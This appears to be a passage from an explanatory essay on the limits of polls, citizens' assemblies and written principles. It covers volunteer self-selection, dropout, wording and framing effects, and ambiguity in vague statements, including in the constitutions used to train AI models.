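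LEXIMIN makes selection fairer among people who volunteered, but it cannot select anyone who did not. In the town's farming district, 500 adults support the statement and 1,500 oppose it. Suppose supporters again volunteer at a rate of 5% and opponents at 2%, wherever they live. The district then produces 25 supporters and 30 opponents, and the rest of the town produces 225 supporters and 70 opponents. The organisers give the district its proportional share of a 40-person panel, eight places. On average, 70% of the panel will still support the statement. The quota removes about one point of a 21-point error, because supporters are still overrepresented among the volunteers within each area.

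Chance adds a further error. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, report that the median panel in an OECD database has 40 members. If 60% of a population favours a policy, the share on a random panel of 40 could easily fall anywhere from 45% to 75%. Some practitioners therefore recommend requiring a supermajority. This offers some protection against an unlucky draw but not against self-selection, since the town's average panel would meet a two-thirds threshold before any discussion.

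### How volunteers differ from everyone else

An Austrian experiment measured this gap directly. In 2024, the heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up an assembly, the Good Council, to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million. Its organisers invited 10,000 randomly selected residents and used the LEXIMIN algorithm to choose 50 members from those who volunteered. The panel closely matched the Austrian population across 35 demographic and attitudinal categories. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the members, a control group of volunteers who were not chosen, and a separate sample of the general population.

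Each person scored 1 for supporting taxes on both wealth and inheritance, 0.5 for supporting one, and 0 for neither. Volunteers who didn't get a place in the assembly averaged 0.93, and the general population averaged 0.76. A gap of 0.11 remained after adjusting for background characteristics. Taking part in the assembly had practically no effect on this score. Without these volunteers as a control group, an observer could have compared assembly members with the public afterwards, found a difference of about 0.14, and concluded that deliberation persuades people to support taxing wealth.

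The assembly did increase members' knowledge. Just over 40% could correctly say roughly how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1% owned, compared with about 15% of the control group. Members also came to agree on how to design the taxes, and 87% favoured exempting the first €1 million of wealth. This convergence is real, but its cause is unclear. The assembly's website had presented the €1 million figure from the start, and Disslbacher and colleagues say their design cannot separate the effects of information, discussion and persuasion.

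Other research suggests that the kind of person who volunteers depends on the setting. The Loop's *Can citizens' assemblies save our ailing democracies?* reports that people are more likely to take part in Irish assemblies if they are well educated, interested in politics, dissatisfied with the political status quo, or think that there is corruption in public life. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members of Lisbon's assembly, which did not use quotas, more often had white-collar jobs and had more formal education. Quotas could correct the imbalance in Lisbon, but an excess of dissatisfied people is harder to correct because no census records dissatisfaction.

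Online consultations often don't invite participants at random. The Moral Machine website, for example, collected judgments about dilemmas for self-driving cars from whoever visited. Using AI to run the discussion may introduce another kind of selection. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion, and expected it to be of lower quality, if they learned that AI would help to run it. The reluctance was greater among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who liked it. These are stated intentions, and actual attendance may differ. But if people act on them, an AI-run consultation would be particularly unreliable on questions about AI, because the people most worried about it would be the most likely to stay away.

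### Remedies and their limits

Comparing volunteers with a control group, as in Austria, separates the effect of taking part from the effect of volunteering. In deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample before inviting its members to a weekend of discussion, so they know the initial opinions of both those who attend and those who decline. They can also survey a control group that does not deliberate, to check whether outside events changed opinions during the same period.

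Dropout can bias a comparison even when people are randomly assigned to groups. Suppose the council had randomly assigned half its volunteers to the discussions and left the other half at home. If opponents dropped out of the discussions at the same rates as before and everyone at home completed the second poll, support would be 76% in the discussion half and 71% in the home half, and the discussions would seem to have raised support. The council could avoid this mistake by comparing each person's first and last answers, which would show that nobody had changed their answer.

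Real assemblies lose people at several stages. At the G1000, a Belgian forum, about 3% of those invited agreed to attend, and only 70% of those selected turned up. The Good Council kept its members better, but 78% of them completed the survey straight after it and 56% (28 people) completed the one eight months later, compared with 74% and 63% of the control group. Disslbacher and colleagues found little sign that people with particular characteristics were more likely to miss the first of these surveys. Members seemed less politically active than the control group after the assembly, but the researchers' earlier survey showed the same gap before it met, so the gap was not evidence that the assembly had made members less active.

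Pollsters most often rely on weighting, which gives extra weight to replies from under-represented groups. It works well when people's chance of answering depends only on the characteristics used for weighting. If 2% of the farming district and 5% of the rest of the town had answered, regardless of their opinions, the raw figure would have been 53%, and weighting by district would have corrected it to exactly 50%. But when supporters everywhere are keener to answer, weighting leaves the figure at 70%, as the quota did, because pollsters who use it are treating the people who answered as similar to those in the same group who did not. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, cite earlier work showing that weighting can even make the bias worse.

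Organisers can also make it easier to accept an invitation. *Can Deliberative Participatory Fora Cure Representation Gaps in France and Germany?* recommends covering participants' expenses, lost income and care costs for children or elderly relatives, and suggests inviting more people from groups that rarely respond. The Good Council paid participants €1,200 per weekend and provided interpreters and childcare. Its pool of volunteers still leaned heavily towards taxing wealth, perhaps because money and childcare help people who are short of time but not people who have no interest in the subject or expect to be outnumbered.

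Following up people who did not answer is slower but addresses the bias directly. Suppose the council sends interviewers to 200 randomly chosen residents out of the 9,650 who ignored the poll, and persuades all of them to answer. About 49% of this group will support the statement. Combining that with the original replies, in proportion to the number of residents each group represents, gives an estimate close to 50%, with a margin of error of about seven points. These 200 interviews would improve the estimate more than thousands of extra volunteers would. But if half of the 200 refuse to answer, the council again has to guess what the missing people think.

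### Bounds on the missing answers

When nobody knows anything about the missing people, the council can still work out what the answers it has rule out. Its 350 replies show that at least 250 of the 10,000 adults support the statement and at least 100 oppose it. True support therefore lies somewhere between 2.5% and 99%. In general, if *m* is the share of respondents who agree and *f* is the share of the population that answers, then

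lowest possible support = *m* × *f*

highest possible support = *m* × *f* + (1 − *f*)

The lower limit on the share who agree assumes that everyone who did not answer disagrees, and the upper limit assumes that they all agree. The gap between the limits equals the share who did not answer, so polling more people at the same response rate does not narrow it.

Dominitz and Manski propose that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" that includes uncertainty about the people who did not respond. They apply this to a *New York Times* and Siena College election poll from the summer of 2024, which had 1,532 respondents and a response rate of about 1.4%. The poll's published margin of error was 2.8 points. Their formula gives a margin of about 49 points when it makes no assumptions about the people who did not respond.

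A margin that wide seems to make every modern poll worthless, and few people would accept the assumptions at its extremes. Dominitz and Manski therefore also consider pollsters who have partial knowledge of the people who didn't reply. If the council had good grounds to believe that between 30% and 70% of the silent residents support the statement, it could conclude that overall support is between 31% and 70%. The method is useful because it makes the assumption explicit. To claim a majority, the council has to assume that more than 49% of the silent residents support the statement, and its 350 replies are little evidence for that.

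Bounds are much more informative when few answers are missing. If 75% of adults had answered and 71% of them agreed, at least 53% of all adults would support the statement. Bounds also work well for dropout. The council lost 55 of its 350 participants, so final support among the original group must lie between 64% and 80%. The first poll found 71%, so the apparent rise to 76% is well within what dropout alone could produce. The same reasoning applies to platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements and leave many of them unanswered.

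### Whether motivated participants judge better

Defenders of assemblies can reply that an unrepresentative group may still be a good one. People who give up their weekends to discuss a subject probably care about it, and may have read more about it than their neighbours. In Austria, 14% of the volunteers who did not get a place could identify the richest 1%'s share of wealth, compared with 9% of the public, but the evidence for a difference was weak once Disslbacher and colleagues adjusted for background. Spada and Peixoto describe a related defence, which they credit to Fishkin among others, that an assembly is supposed to show what the public would think after considering the arguments rather than reproduce its raw opinions.

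On this view, an assembly's disagreement with voters is no objection to it. Policy Exchange's *Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), a critical report by a British think tank, argues that assemblies are poor predictors of the popular votes that follow them. But a mismatch could arise because an assembly attracted unusual people or because its members learned something that voters did not, and we cannot tell which from the vote alone. The public does seem to care who is in an assembly. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, Germann (2025) found that involving an assembly made a decision seem more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership substantially reduced this benefit and larger ones could eliminate it.

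The defence is strongest when people volunteer because they are well informed, whichever side they are on. It is much weaker when one side is just keener to take part. A farmer whose income depends on cages is as motivated as any campaigner. An assembly where almost everyone starts on the same side also has few people to argue the other, so its members may never hear the arguments that would have changed their minds.

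The symmetry test shows how one-sided enthusiasm weakens a poll as evidence. Suppose residents are slightly better than chance at judging the matter: 55% would support the statement if the case against cages were sound, and 45% if it were not. Supporters are still two and a half times as likely to answer as opponents. The poll will report about 75% support if the case is sound and about 67% if it is not. The council announces a large majority either way, so the majority itself is no evidence about cages. Someone who knew both response rates could still learn something from whether the poll reported 75% or 67%, but the council knows only that 350 people replied.

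## How the question is worded

Even if all 10,000 adults in the town replied, the result would still depend on how the council worded the question. As before, 4,000 residents firmly oppose cages, 4,000 firmly accept them, and 2,000 lean only slightly one way or the other. Suppose these 2,000 agree with any statement they are given, perhaps out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort. "Hens should not be kept in cages" then gets 6,000 yeses, or 60%, and so does "Keeping hens in cages is acceptable". A campaigner could publish the first result and an egg producer the second, and both would be reporting a poll accurately.

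Survey researchers call this habit acquiescence, or yes-saying. Asking people about both a statement and its opposite reveals it, because nobody can consistently agree with both. If *a*% agree with a statement and *b*% with its opposite, at least (*a* + *b* − 100)% must agree with both. In the town, this minimum is 20%, which is all of the leaners.

The council could also count each "no" to the second statement as support for the first, and average the two results. This gives (60 + 40) / 2 = 50%, which is correct only because the leaners are evenly split. If 1,500 of them leaned against cages, true support would be 55% and the average would still be 50%. Averaging cancels out the yes-saying, but it doesn't show which way the leaners lean, because their answers didn't express it.

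### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Reversing a question can also have the opposite effect. In 1941, Donald Rugg published an experiment that Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, describes as part of survey lore. He asked a random half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Seventy-five percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them.

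Yes-saying cannot explain this gap, because it would push the total of yeses to opposite questions above 100%. In Rugg's experiment the total is at most 79%, so about a fifth of the public would apparently have said yes to neither question. Frankovic, who directed surveys for CBS News, suggests that "forbid" is a strong negative while "allow" may imply approval, or that people without strong opinions endorse neither option. If the town's leaners behaved this way, 40% of residents would say that cages should be forbidden, but 60% would say that they should not be allowed.

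Later experiments gave mixed results. In the US General Social Survey of 1989, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. But in another experiment that year, 34% would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic regards gaps of ten percentage points or more as unusual.

Moral terms also differ in strength. In the study *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 short scenarios using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This difference can be reasonable, since someone can think a farmer's practice is wrong without blaming the farmer. So two polls on farm cages could get different results because respondents were answering different moral questions.

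### Answers from people with no view

Some respondents have no leaning until they are asked for one. Suppose that in a neighbouring town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 oppose cages, 3,000 accept them and 6,000 have never thought about it. Opposition is 10% among all adults and 25% among those with a view. If the other 6,000 answer at random, the council will report about 40% opposition. If they agree with any statement they are given, the council could report 70% opposition by asking whether they agree that cages are wrong.

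Asking the same people again a few weeks later gives a rough estimate of how many are guessing. People who answer at random change their answer about half the time, so the number of guessers is about twice the number of people who switch. In the neighbouring town, 30% would switch, which correctly implies that 60% were guessing. The method overestimates guessing if some people really change their minds, and it misses yes-sayers because they give the same answer every time.

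A more direct approach is to let people say they have no view. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey about self-driving cars, included a "no preference" option, and participants chose it in nearly one in five scenarios. But people may also choose "no preference" because they have concluded after thought that two outcomes are equally bad, so a pollster needs a separate "don't know" option.

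### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing experiment changed only the wording of the options. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of this group chose the safe programme.

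Another group read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, while the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the safe programme, although it still left 200 people alive. People tended to avoid risk when they read about lives saved but to accept it when they read about lives lost.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found similar effects in the trolley problem, a moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People agreed more readily with diverting it when the wording mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one. But Petrinovich and O'Neill add that such effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

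The psychologist David Mandel disputes that the disease descriptions are equivalent. He argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The safe programme would then look better in the first version and worse in the second, so respondents would not be making a mistake.

### Order effects among philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether professional philosophers, who think about these cases for a living, are less likely to make such mistakes. They changed the order in which people read pairs of moral scenarios, and the philosophers showed order effects about as large as those in two comparison groups.

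Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that might protect experts. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one scenario, someone diverts the boxcar and it kills one person, and in the other, someone pushes a hiker into its path.

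Ratings of diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when people read that scenario first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. Ratings of pushing the hiker changed much less. People who had just condemned the push tended to judge the diversion harshly too, but people who had accepted the diversion did not go on to accept the push. As a result, 45% of those who read about the push first rated the two acts the same, compared with 24% of those who read about the diversion first.

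The same participants also answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when they were worded in terms of people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. This counts against Mandel's explanation, because experts who know the problem presumably know that its numbers are exact. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that his explanation predicts the same effect in a second scenario, but participants' second answers moved towards their first.

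Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took much longer to answer but were just as susceptible to the effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also did not find smaller effects among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had stable opinions about them. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the findings on order.

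The evidence about general principles is weaker. In 2012, the order of the scenarios changed how many philosophers thought it worse to kill one person as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. 62% agreed after one order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 experiment, the corresponding figures were 59% and 62%. This difference was in the opposite direction, and chance could easily explain it.

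### The Moral Machine and the missing option

A question can also leave out the answer that people want to give. Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when it had to kill one of them. The site collected about 40 million decisions from over 2.3 million people. In 2018, a team led by Edmond Awad used these decisions to estimate how much each characteristic of a group, such as its members' ages, changed its chance of being spared, averaging over everything else. The results included strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, and a weak preference for saving women over men.

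Someone who thought the car should ignore sex had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, therefore asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one characteristic at a time and gave some of them the option of treating both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. The forced choice had produced a large majority for a preference that almost nobody wanted cars to act on.

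The phrase "treat equally" may have attracted people because it was the only option that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray addressed this in a second survey of 843 Americans, whose third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal characteristics. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law.

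In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered that visitors could have ignored a characteristic by basing their choices on the others. If millions had done so, the analysis would have found no preference on that characteristic. They also pointed out that Bigman and Gray's second wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. A harsher but equally valid wording, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", might reduce support further.

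The Moral Machine team also had slider data relevant to the dispute. After making 13 decisions, visitors could use sliders to show how much each characteristic should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. Responses from 585,531 people confirmed the strong preferences, including the one for saving the young. For sex and fitness, the most common response was equality. The clearest conflict with the original results was over social status, where people's choices had favoured saving high-status characters but their slider responses favoured equal treatment.

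Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the earlier choices. This may have drawn people towards the original results, although more than 99% of them moved at least one slider. Both methods suggest that people do not want cars to consider sex, fitness or status. The two methods give different results on age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. A government claiming public support for favouring children would therefore have to say which question it had asked.

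### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

If people reach opposite verdicts on morally equivalent descriptions, at least one verdict is wrong. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses these experiments to argue more broadly that framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances, that we ought to know this, and that we therefore should not trust those intuitions without supporting arguments. He is arguing against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without being inferred from anything else.

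Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the reliability of moral intuitions depends on how often framing changes a judgment. In one experiment she discusses, participants judged a man who lies to sell a defective car, in one case to a stranger and in another to a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. From this 22-point difference, she infers that a random participant had a 78% chance of giving the same answer in either order.

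Across the studies Demaree-Cotton reviewed, people had on average about an 80% chance of giving the same answer when the framing changed. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if its chance of error is as high as 45%, and Demaree-Cotton argues that framing effects do not show an error rate close to that. She also expects framing to have smaller effects on everyday moral questions, because other research has found that it matters less when people have strong attitudes. The results for philosophers who reported stable opinions are a reason not to rely too heavily on this expectation, although those philosophers were judging trolley problems, which are not everyday questions.

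Her 80% is really an upper limit on stability. The car experiment showed each person only one order, so it measured the net change and not the number of people who would have switched. Some people may have moved in the opposite direction and cancelled others out. If *p* is the share who agree with one version and *q* the share who agree with the other, then

smallest possible share who switch = the difference between *p* and *q*

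largest possible share who switch = *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller

In the car experiment, the share could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to show both versions to the same people.

Stable judgments can also be inaccurate. Someone who always thinks that hens' suffering is unimportant may be wrong every time. The 20% figure may also understate the problem outside the laboratory, where several influences can act at once. If three independent influences each left 80% of judgments unchanged, only about half would remain unchanged by all three. Demaree-Cotton considered this possibility but said that no research had tested how such influences combine.

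McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They included only experiments comparing positive and negative descriptions, such as lives saved and lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations in experiments that showed each person one version. It fell to 0.22 after they adjusted for the likelihood that journals had published fewer small studies with weak results.

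For a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, a standard conversion turns these effects into gaps of about 22 and 10 percentage points. The larger is close to Demaree-Cotton's average, and the smaller is half that average. McDonald and colleagues nevertheless conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests, partly because they reject her way of using a difference between groups to estimate the chance that an individual would switch answers. More than four-fifths of the effects they compared by scenario came from the disease problem or variations on it. Demaree-Cotton had excluded the original problem because its question is about which programme people favour, not which is morally right.

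For someone reading a poll, the size of the majority matters more than the dispute about intuitionism. A ten-point gap between wordings could turn 46% support into 56%, but it could not make an evenly divided town appear 90% in favor. A narrow majority that appears under only one of two equivalent wordings is therefore little evidence that the town supports a ban.

### Checking the wording

Telling respondents to think carefully did not help in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, so pollsters need to check for wording effects themselves. The simplest way is to repeat Rugg's experiment and give random halves of the sample different wordings. Frankovic reports that CBS News and *The New York Times* do this routinely. With 500 people in each half, a gap of more than about six points is unlikely to be due to chance. The test can show that wording matters but not which wording is better. Pollsters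 can randomise the order of questions in the same way.

A set of questions should also include reversed statements, so that someone who agrees with everything isn't counted as a strong supporter of one side. A "no view" box would separate out people who only lean one way, and asking them which way they lean would show that they are evenly split. The council should publish the share who ticked the box, so that readers can see how many people had no firm opinion.

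If different wordings still give different results, the council can publish the range, such as "between 40% and 60% of residents oppose cages, depending on the question." A range makes a weaker headline than a single figure, but it stops anyone from choosing the most convenient result. The wordings have to be reasonable ways of asking the same thing, because a vaguer statement could attract more support by committing people to less.

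The council should also settle on the wordings before it sees any results. An official who tries ten versions and publishes two can choose a pair that makes the range look narrow, or a pair that both came out above 50%. One solution is to ask a farmer and an animal welfare campaigner to each write a version. If a large majority opposes cages even with the farmer's wording, the farmer will find it hard to blame the result on the question.

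## Agreement on vague statements

A farmer and a campaigner who had to agree on one question about cages might settle on "Hens should be treated humanely", because neither would lose anything by it. Suppose the council puts this statement to all 10,000 adults and 95% agree. It then asks those 9,500 people whether treating hens humanely rules out cages, and they split evenly. Only 4,750 people, or 47.5% of the town's adults, agree with the statement and think it rules out cages. A campaigner could still cite the 95% in support of a ban, and an egg producer could cite it as proof that the public is happy with farms that describe themselves as humane.

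Many people suspect that vague statements win support because each reader supplies a meaning she likes and endorses that. If so, the 95% agreement fails the symmetry test as evidence about cages, since residents would have endorsed the statement whether or not the case against cages was sound. It could still be evidence for a weaker claim, such as that how people treat hens matters morally at all.

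### Shared practices and shared words

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When an abstract question divides them, they move to a more particular one. He defended such agreements because he thought they helped keep societies stable and let people with very different outlooks show each other respect.

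In the town, a vet might vote to ban cages because hens suffer in them, a priest because God entrusted animals to human care, and a food inspector because she thinks cages spread salmonella. They agree on what farmers may do, even if they never agree on why cages are wrong.

People can also agree on an abstraction without settling the particulars. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, called this another kind of incompletely theorised agreement. He considered agreement on formulas such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making a constitution, and agreement on particular doctrines and practices crucial to living under one.

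An endorsement rate looks the same in both situations, but the difference matters to a farmer deciding whether to buy new cages. If the vet, the priest and the inspector win the vote, he learns that he can't use the cages, whereas he learns almost nothing about whether he can use them from a town vote for humane treatment.

Agreement on a practice can break down when circumstances change, because people's reasons determine how they judge new cases. If a manufacturer designs a cage that prevents salmonella, the inspector will drop her objection and leave the coalition. However, people who support the same practice for different reasons are less likely to share a mistake, although Miller's example of religious leaders shows that their agreement can also be a coincidence. A related idea is John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks support the same political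 principles.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

On 10 December 1948, 48 of the United Nations' 58 members voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and none voted against it. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain made a famous comment on how so many people could agree, which First Things' *Reflections on the UDHR* quotes as "Yes, we agree about the rights, but on condition no one asks us why." According to the Catholic Herald, he later attributed it to people with opposed ideologies who had agreed on a draft list of rights. Maritain saw the Declaration as a practical project that needed shared convictions about action but no shared theory.

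First Things connects the remark with a survey of scholars and statesmen by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, whose organisers were surprised to receive very similar lists of rights from all over the world. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) gives reasons to be less impressed. UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 surveys in 1947 and received about 60 replies. It also enclosed a list of rights to consider, which may have made the answers more alike.

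The survey had little influence on the Declaration. The commission drafting it voted 8 to 4 against circulating or using UNESCO's report, and most of its members apparently hadn't known the survey was under way. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, calls Maritain's own role in the drafting marginal. The historian Samuel Moyn also says that Maritain was not directly involved, in an interview for the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights*. Maritain's remark describes one kind of agreement well, but it is weak evidence of how governments came to agree on the Declaration.

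Some survey respondents were more concerned about what the agreement left open. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce wanted a public international debate on the principles behind human dignity, which would have meant asking everyone why they agreed. The British poet and art historian Herbert Read doubted that people in different countries could use the same words for rights "without ambiguity and misunderstanding".

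Read's worry is more serious than a lack of shared reasons, because people may not agree about the rights either. Article 3 of the Declaration gives everyone a right to life, but countries that executed prisoners voted for it alongside countries that had abolished the death penalty, so they had agreed only on words where executions were concerned. They came much closer to agreeing on a practice in Article 4, which prohibits slavery.

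### The DELTA measure of ambiguity

To find out whether people who endorse a statement agree on a practice, someone has to ask them about particular cases. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, built a measure called DELTA on this idea. Raters read a policy and decide whether it permits each of several cases, without saying whether they like the policy. If *p* is the share who think the policy permits a case, then

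disagreement on the case = 4*p*(1 − *p*)

The formula comes from the chance that two randomly drawn verdicts conflict, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This chance is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's DELTA score is its average disagreement over all cases.

Suppose residents apply "Hens should be treated humanely" to two farms. Half of them think it permits a farm with cages, so disagreement on that farm is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. 90% think it permits a farm that keeps its hens in a crowded barn, so disagreement there is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The DELTA score is the mean of the two, 0.68. "Hens should not be kept in cages" would score only about 0.08 if 2% of residents thought it permitted the cages and 98% thought it permitted the barn. The humane treatment statement, which 95% of the town endorsed, is therefore far more ambiguous than the cage statement, which divided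 the town in half.

The score depends heavily on the choice of cases. If the council added the case of a farmer who kicks his hens, and everyone thought the humane statement ruled out the kicking, the score would fall from 0.68 to 0.45 with no change in the wording. Dong and colleagues say that DELTA scores are meaningful only for comparing policies that the same kinds of raters have applied to the same cases.

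Raters also say whether the policy prohibits the case, and someone who answers no to both questions counts as half a yes. A statement can therefore score 1 if half the town thinks it forbids cages and half thinks it allows them, or if every resident thinks it doesn't settle the matter. Dong and colleagues show how to divide the score into conflict between raters and indecision within each rater. The suspicion about vague statements mainly concerns conflict, because people who are undecided about what a statement means can't be reading their own view into it.

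### Do vague statements win over opponents?

Paying people to rate hundreds of statements would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues mostly used simulated raters. One language model wrote the cases and invented people with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Another model then answered as each of these characters.

Dong and colleagues compared the simulation with people's judgments on 20 university speech policies, ranging from a ban on inciting imminent lawless action to a bare commitment to truth. Thirty Americans, divided evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The simulated and human rankings of the policies correlated only moderately, at 0.48. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well, because a model can rate a policy as ambiguous just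 for sounding vague. When they wrote vague-sounding policies that everyone would apply in the same way, direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order.

The researchers then scored the ambiguity of statements from four consultations on Polis, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. For the 413 statements with enough votes, they compared ambiguity with a bridging score, defined as the lower of a statement's support rates in two opposing groups. If vagueness helps people agree across a divide, more ambiguous statements should have had higher bridging scores. None of the four consultations showed a stable relationship of this kind. In the Austrian consultation on energy, ambiguous statements tended to have slightly lower bridging scores.

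A second dataset came from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that wrote statements for small groups in Britain. Dong and colleagues looked at groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal under discussion. More ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones, but the share of people who disagreed changed little. Vagueness seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents. A yes-or-no poll would miss much of this effect, because someone who moves from strong to slight agreement still counts as a yes.

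Dong and colleagues suggest that vague statements may fail to reassure either side. A farmer who reads "humanely" may fear a ban, while a campaigner may fear that nothing will change. This is plausible, but the evidence against the usual suspicion that vagueness helps statements bridge is weaker than it looks. If simulated scores correlate with human ones at only 0.48, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and bridging would show up as roughly 0.14. With between 63 and 133 statements per consultation, chance could easily hide a correlation that small. Chance is a less likely explanation for the lack of a consistent positive result across all four consultations, but nobody checked the simulated raters against people on these statements, which a language model had also translated into English.

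The comparison was also between different statements, not between vague and precise versions of the same proposal. The vague ones may have differed in length or tone, which Dong and colleagues did not adjust for. Most importantly for the council, an average over statements that ordinary participants wrote does not show what a determined drafter could achieve, since he needs only one vague statement that works.

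### Written principles for AI systems

Some companies train language models with a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. During training, a model judges which responses follow the principles, so its interpretation of them affects what the finished system learns.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Five other models judged whether responses in real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did not all agree in more than 85%. In an Anthropic project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for AI, and He and colleagues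 think many of the proposals would be too vague to work as laws.

Small changes in wording greatly reduced disagreement in a further experiment, in which one model applied five of the rules using 12 methods of legal interpretation. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. When the researchers changed it to require that responses not "promote or condone" them, measured disagreement fell by about 90%. But the new rule also demands less, since a bread recipe satisfies it without opposing torture. Most of the people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, although He and colleagues warn that a more consistent rule may still not be what its writers intended.

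A list of principles can also leave a decision open because nobody has said how to weigh them against each other. In the town, "Hens should be treated humanely" and "Eggs should be affordable" might both get 95% support, but residents would still have to decide what to do if cages made eggs cheaper. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They used language models to infer principles from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, then applied each list of principles in two ways. In the first, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the second, a model decided which answer each principle favoured, and the answer favoured by the most principles won.

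The two methods selected the same answer 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Better-written principles raised the figure to 78%. These figures compare two methods, so they do not measure how often two people would disagree about a constitution.

Clifford and colleagues also had different models apply the same single principle. When two models both rated it relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. When the same model judged twice, its two judgments matched only about 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models came from inconsistency within each model, and a smaller part from differences in how the models interpreted the words.

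### When to leave a dispute open

Legislators sometimes make a law vague on purpose. He and colleagues explain that if a law can be read in several ways, each drafter can focus on the reading they prefer and be more willing to vote for the law. A broad standard can also cover situations nobody foresaw. For example, a law requiring "humane" treatment could apply to a type of henhouse that hasn't been invented yet.

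Vague laws are tolerable partly because other institutions can settle what they mean. Agencies write detailed regulations, courts decide particular cases, and legislators can amend a law that causes trouble. American courts can also strike down a law that is too vague to guide people's behaviour. He et al. point out that training a model on a constitution involves no comparable safeguards.

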